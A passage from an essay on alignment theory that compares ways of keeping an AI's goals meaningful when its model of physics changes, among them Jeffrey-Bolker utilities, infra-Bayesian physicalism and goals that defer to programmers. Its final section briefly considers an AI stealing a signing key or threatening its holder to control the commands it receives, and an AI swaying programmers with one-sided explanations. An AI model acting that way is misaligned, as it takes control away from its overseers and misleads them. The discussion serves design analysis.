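where *w* ranges over possible universes. A universe has no effect on the choice of action if its probability is zero, and none if its utility is the same whatever the agent does. So suppose the second agent thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that it is inside the atomic computer. It will still ignore a plan that turns a mountain of coal into diamond, and prefer one that might produce a single diamond outside the computer.

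Strictly speaking, AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis, because it never abandons its ontology and so its utility function always applies. If its hypotheses are flexible enough, it models new data clumsily using its existing concepts. Otherwise, its predictions get worse. Two AIXI-atomic agents would have a distance of zero between their goals, but neither would make the diamonds its designers wanted. Designers today could start from quantum physics instead, but physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may have more to discover.

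A milder version fixes the language of the hypotheses but leaves their content open. Arbital suggests networks of causes and effects, in which a program could search for "the cause of pictures of diamonds" and repeat the search whenever the model changed. We could run the same search on a predecessor and its successor. But the simplest causal network might describe the world only by simulating another program, and the search would have to interpret that program too. The search might also find several causes, such as a diamond and a screen that shows one.

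### Propositions instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski attributes part of the problem to the usual definition of a utility function, which takes a complete physical description of the universe as input. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function has to include a way of detecting beauty in quarks, and it stops working if the physics is revised. Demski prefers a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns probabilities and utilities to propositions the agent can entertain and doesn't need a list of basic states. Propositions about chairs have the same standing as propositions about quarks, and neither kind has to be defined in terms of the other.

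The utilities have to fit together. If *A* and *B* can't both be true, then

*U*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*U*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*U*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

Suppose a system assigns a utility of 10 to "the next crate contains jade", and then learns that jade is two minerals, equally likely to be in the crate. The old proposition still has a utility, so the system can keep planning. The rule requires the utilities of the two minerals to average 10, but they could be 10 and 10, or 15 and 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that incomplete preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that there is some consistent way to complete them. Both pairs of numbers meet that requirement.

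Demski also gives an example in which evaluating whole worlds is impossible. An agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A complete world is an endless record of days, and a program reading a record with no presses can never output −10, because a press could still come later. If the agent assigns utilities to propositions instead, it needs only its current probability *p* that it will ever press the button, which gives a utility of 20*p* − 10. A reviewer replied that *p* may be uncomputable too. If the agent presses the button only when a randomly chosen program halts, no algorithm can calculate the probability.

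*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends the framework because it includes everything the agent can think about and leaves out what the agent considers impossible. Leonard Savage's older theory requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, however absurd, such as a nuclear war if it rains. But leaving out the impossible causes a problem for goals. Once the phlogiston controller was certain that phlogiston didn't exist, it would drop "there is phlogiston in the air" from its list, and no error would alert its operators.

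We could compare two systems' goals on the propositions that both can entertain, but an agent's preferences don't separate its goal from its beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that preferences in Jeffrey's theory don't determine a single probability function. Take a delivery robot for which a parcel may be early, on time or late:

| Outcome | Probability, first account | Utility, first account | Probability, second account | Utility, second account |
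|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| On time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Late | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

Both accounts rank every combination of these outcomes in the same order because probability times utility is the same for each outcome. In the second account, the robot thinks lateness is less likely but dislikes it more. If we weighted the outcomes equally and used EPIC's Pearson distance, the utilities in the two accounts would be 0.14 apart, even though both accounts describe the same robot. Knowing more about the robot's beliefs would remove the ambiguity, and engineers could perhaps learn this by looking inside the system.

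The same reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* accepted that ontology is a real problem but thought the framework offered only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their utilities, then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. The framework does seem to help an agent that learns new physics gradually, since "Alice is well" can stay on its list of propositions while it learns which arrangements of atoms make Alice well. A successor trained from scratch may lack that proposition, in which case somebody would have to translate it.

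### Which computations the universe runs

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel consider a solution much like de Blanc's. Every hypothesis about physics would come with a map to one fixed ontology, and the agent's values would be defined in that ontology. They reject this because the map makes strange hypotheses too easy to specify. Once a hypothesis can describe paperclips, it takes little more to add that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red.

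Another approach defines value over computations. Hypotheses may differ about what the universe consists of, but they all refer to the same list of programs. The agent's *loss function*, a utility function with the sign reversed, depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses arithmetic to explain what it means for the universe to run a program. Suppose 7 × 9 could have been 42. If nothing in the physical world would have been different, the universe hasn't computed 7 × 9. But if somebody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, or laid out seven rows of nine stones, the physical facts fit only the answer 63, so the universe has computed it. This test requires the agent to treat the answer as open. If the agent used an ordinary probability distribution that was already certain of 63, the universe would appear to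 run every program. The theory therefore represents beliefs as a set of distributions and judges each action by its worst expected result within the set, an approach called *infra-Bayesianism*.

To define a diamond maximiser this way, a designer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning and writes a program that simulates it. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computation that produces it. The universe may run on deeper laws the designer doesn't know, as long as its behaviour carries out that computation. Kosoy and Appel say there is no single right theory to pick. A chemical definition of diamond and a quantum one might agree in our universe and differ in others, so the designer still has to choose between definitions, as with carbon-14.

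*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that all infra-Bayesian physicalist agents have loss functions with the same domain, so it is trivial to define what it means for two of them to have the same goal. AIXI-like agents with different sensors have no such common domain. In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy says the theory solves the ontology problem by asserting that computations are the correct ontology, with further methods for translating other ontologies into it. But nobody has trained a network whose goal is given as such a loss function, so to compare two trained networks, someone would have to translate both of their goals into statements about programs.

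Defining the goal this way also changes it. A sufficiently complete simulation of a diamond runs the same computation as the diamond, so the maximiser can count the simulation as a diamond. A jeweller would care a great deal whether a diamond was real or simulated, though people who want a safe mind to exist may not care whether it runs on a brain or a computer.

The best-known objection is to the theory's *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never make things worse. An agent that cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room must rank having neither as worst, or tied for worst, and having both as best, even if green rooms are torture. The principle also implies that no world can be worse than an empty one, though most people can imagine worlds that are.

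*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this restriction with a new rule under which, roughly speaking, the universe counts as running only the computations that the physical facts require. Under the old rule, narrowing the agent's beliefs never added possibilities about which computations are running, and the new rule loses this attractive property. The theory also has no proof yet that such an agent can learn to act well from experience.

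### Goals that defer to people

An AI could also have the goal of doing what its programmers tell it, and ask them whenever a concept shifts. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong separates easy extensions of a concept from hard ones. A car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but after an extreme change of ontology it may be unclear what to do. The AI would only have to ask about the hard cases. Arbital recommends asking over averaging the possible translations, especially when they lead to different plans. In the corridor, asking the programmers would have replaced the value of 0.503, which nobody chose.

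On this approach, two systems would have the same goal if they asked the same people the same questions and followed the answers. This leaves much less to compare than two whole ontologies. But the AI still needs the concept "programmer" to know whom to ask. If its instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to identify the programmers, and it can't ask them for help until it has identified them.

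One reply is to identify the programmers by their role, as the agents that caused the AI's code to exist. This description doesn't mention what people consist of, so it could still apply after the AI's theory of physics changes. It works less well for successors, because a predecessor that helped write a successor's code is also one of its causes, and the successor might direct its questions to the predecessor instead of the programmers. Designers could require the programmers to be human, but then the concept "human" would also have to still apply under the new theory.

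Designers could also tell the AI to obey any message signed with a secret cryptographic key. Checking a signature is arithmetic, so they wouldn't have to translate the concept of a person into the AI's concepts. But the goal would then be about percepts again. An AI that could steal the key, or threaten whoever held it, could control which signed messages it received, much as an agent with a delusion box can control its own percepts.

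I think the regress is less serious in practice than it looks, because the AI doesn't need a definition of "programmer" that covers every possible world. Christiano and colleagues' argument for settling only the clear cases applies here. On an ordinary day it is obvious who works at the company, and an AI could stop and ask before carrying out any plan that would make this unclear. It could also ask about a change of ontology before it stops using the old model, while it can still use that model to identify its programmers. A company replacing one system with another could similarly keep the old system running until the new one had shown that it could identify the right people.

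The content of the question is a harder problem, because programmers who have never heard of neutrons can't decide about carbon-14 until somebody explains it. The AI therefore has to translate its new concepts into theirs. This is a smaller task than translating the whole goal, and other experts can check the explanation. But a one-sided explanation could sway the programmers, and the records would contain only the fact that the AI had asked. One-sided examples could sway a predecessor learning about carbon-14 in the same way.
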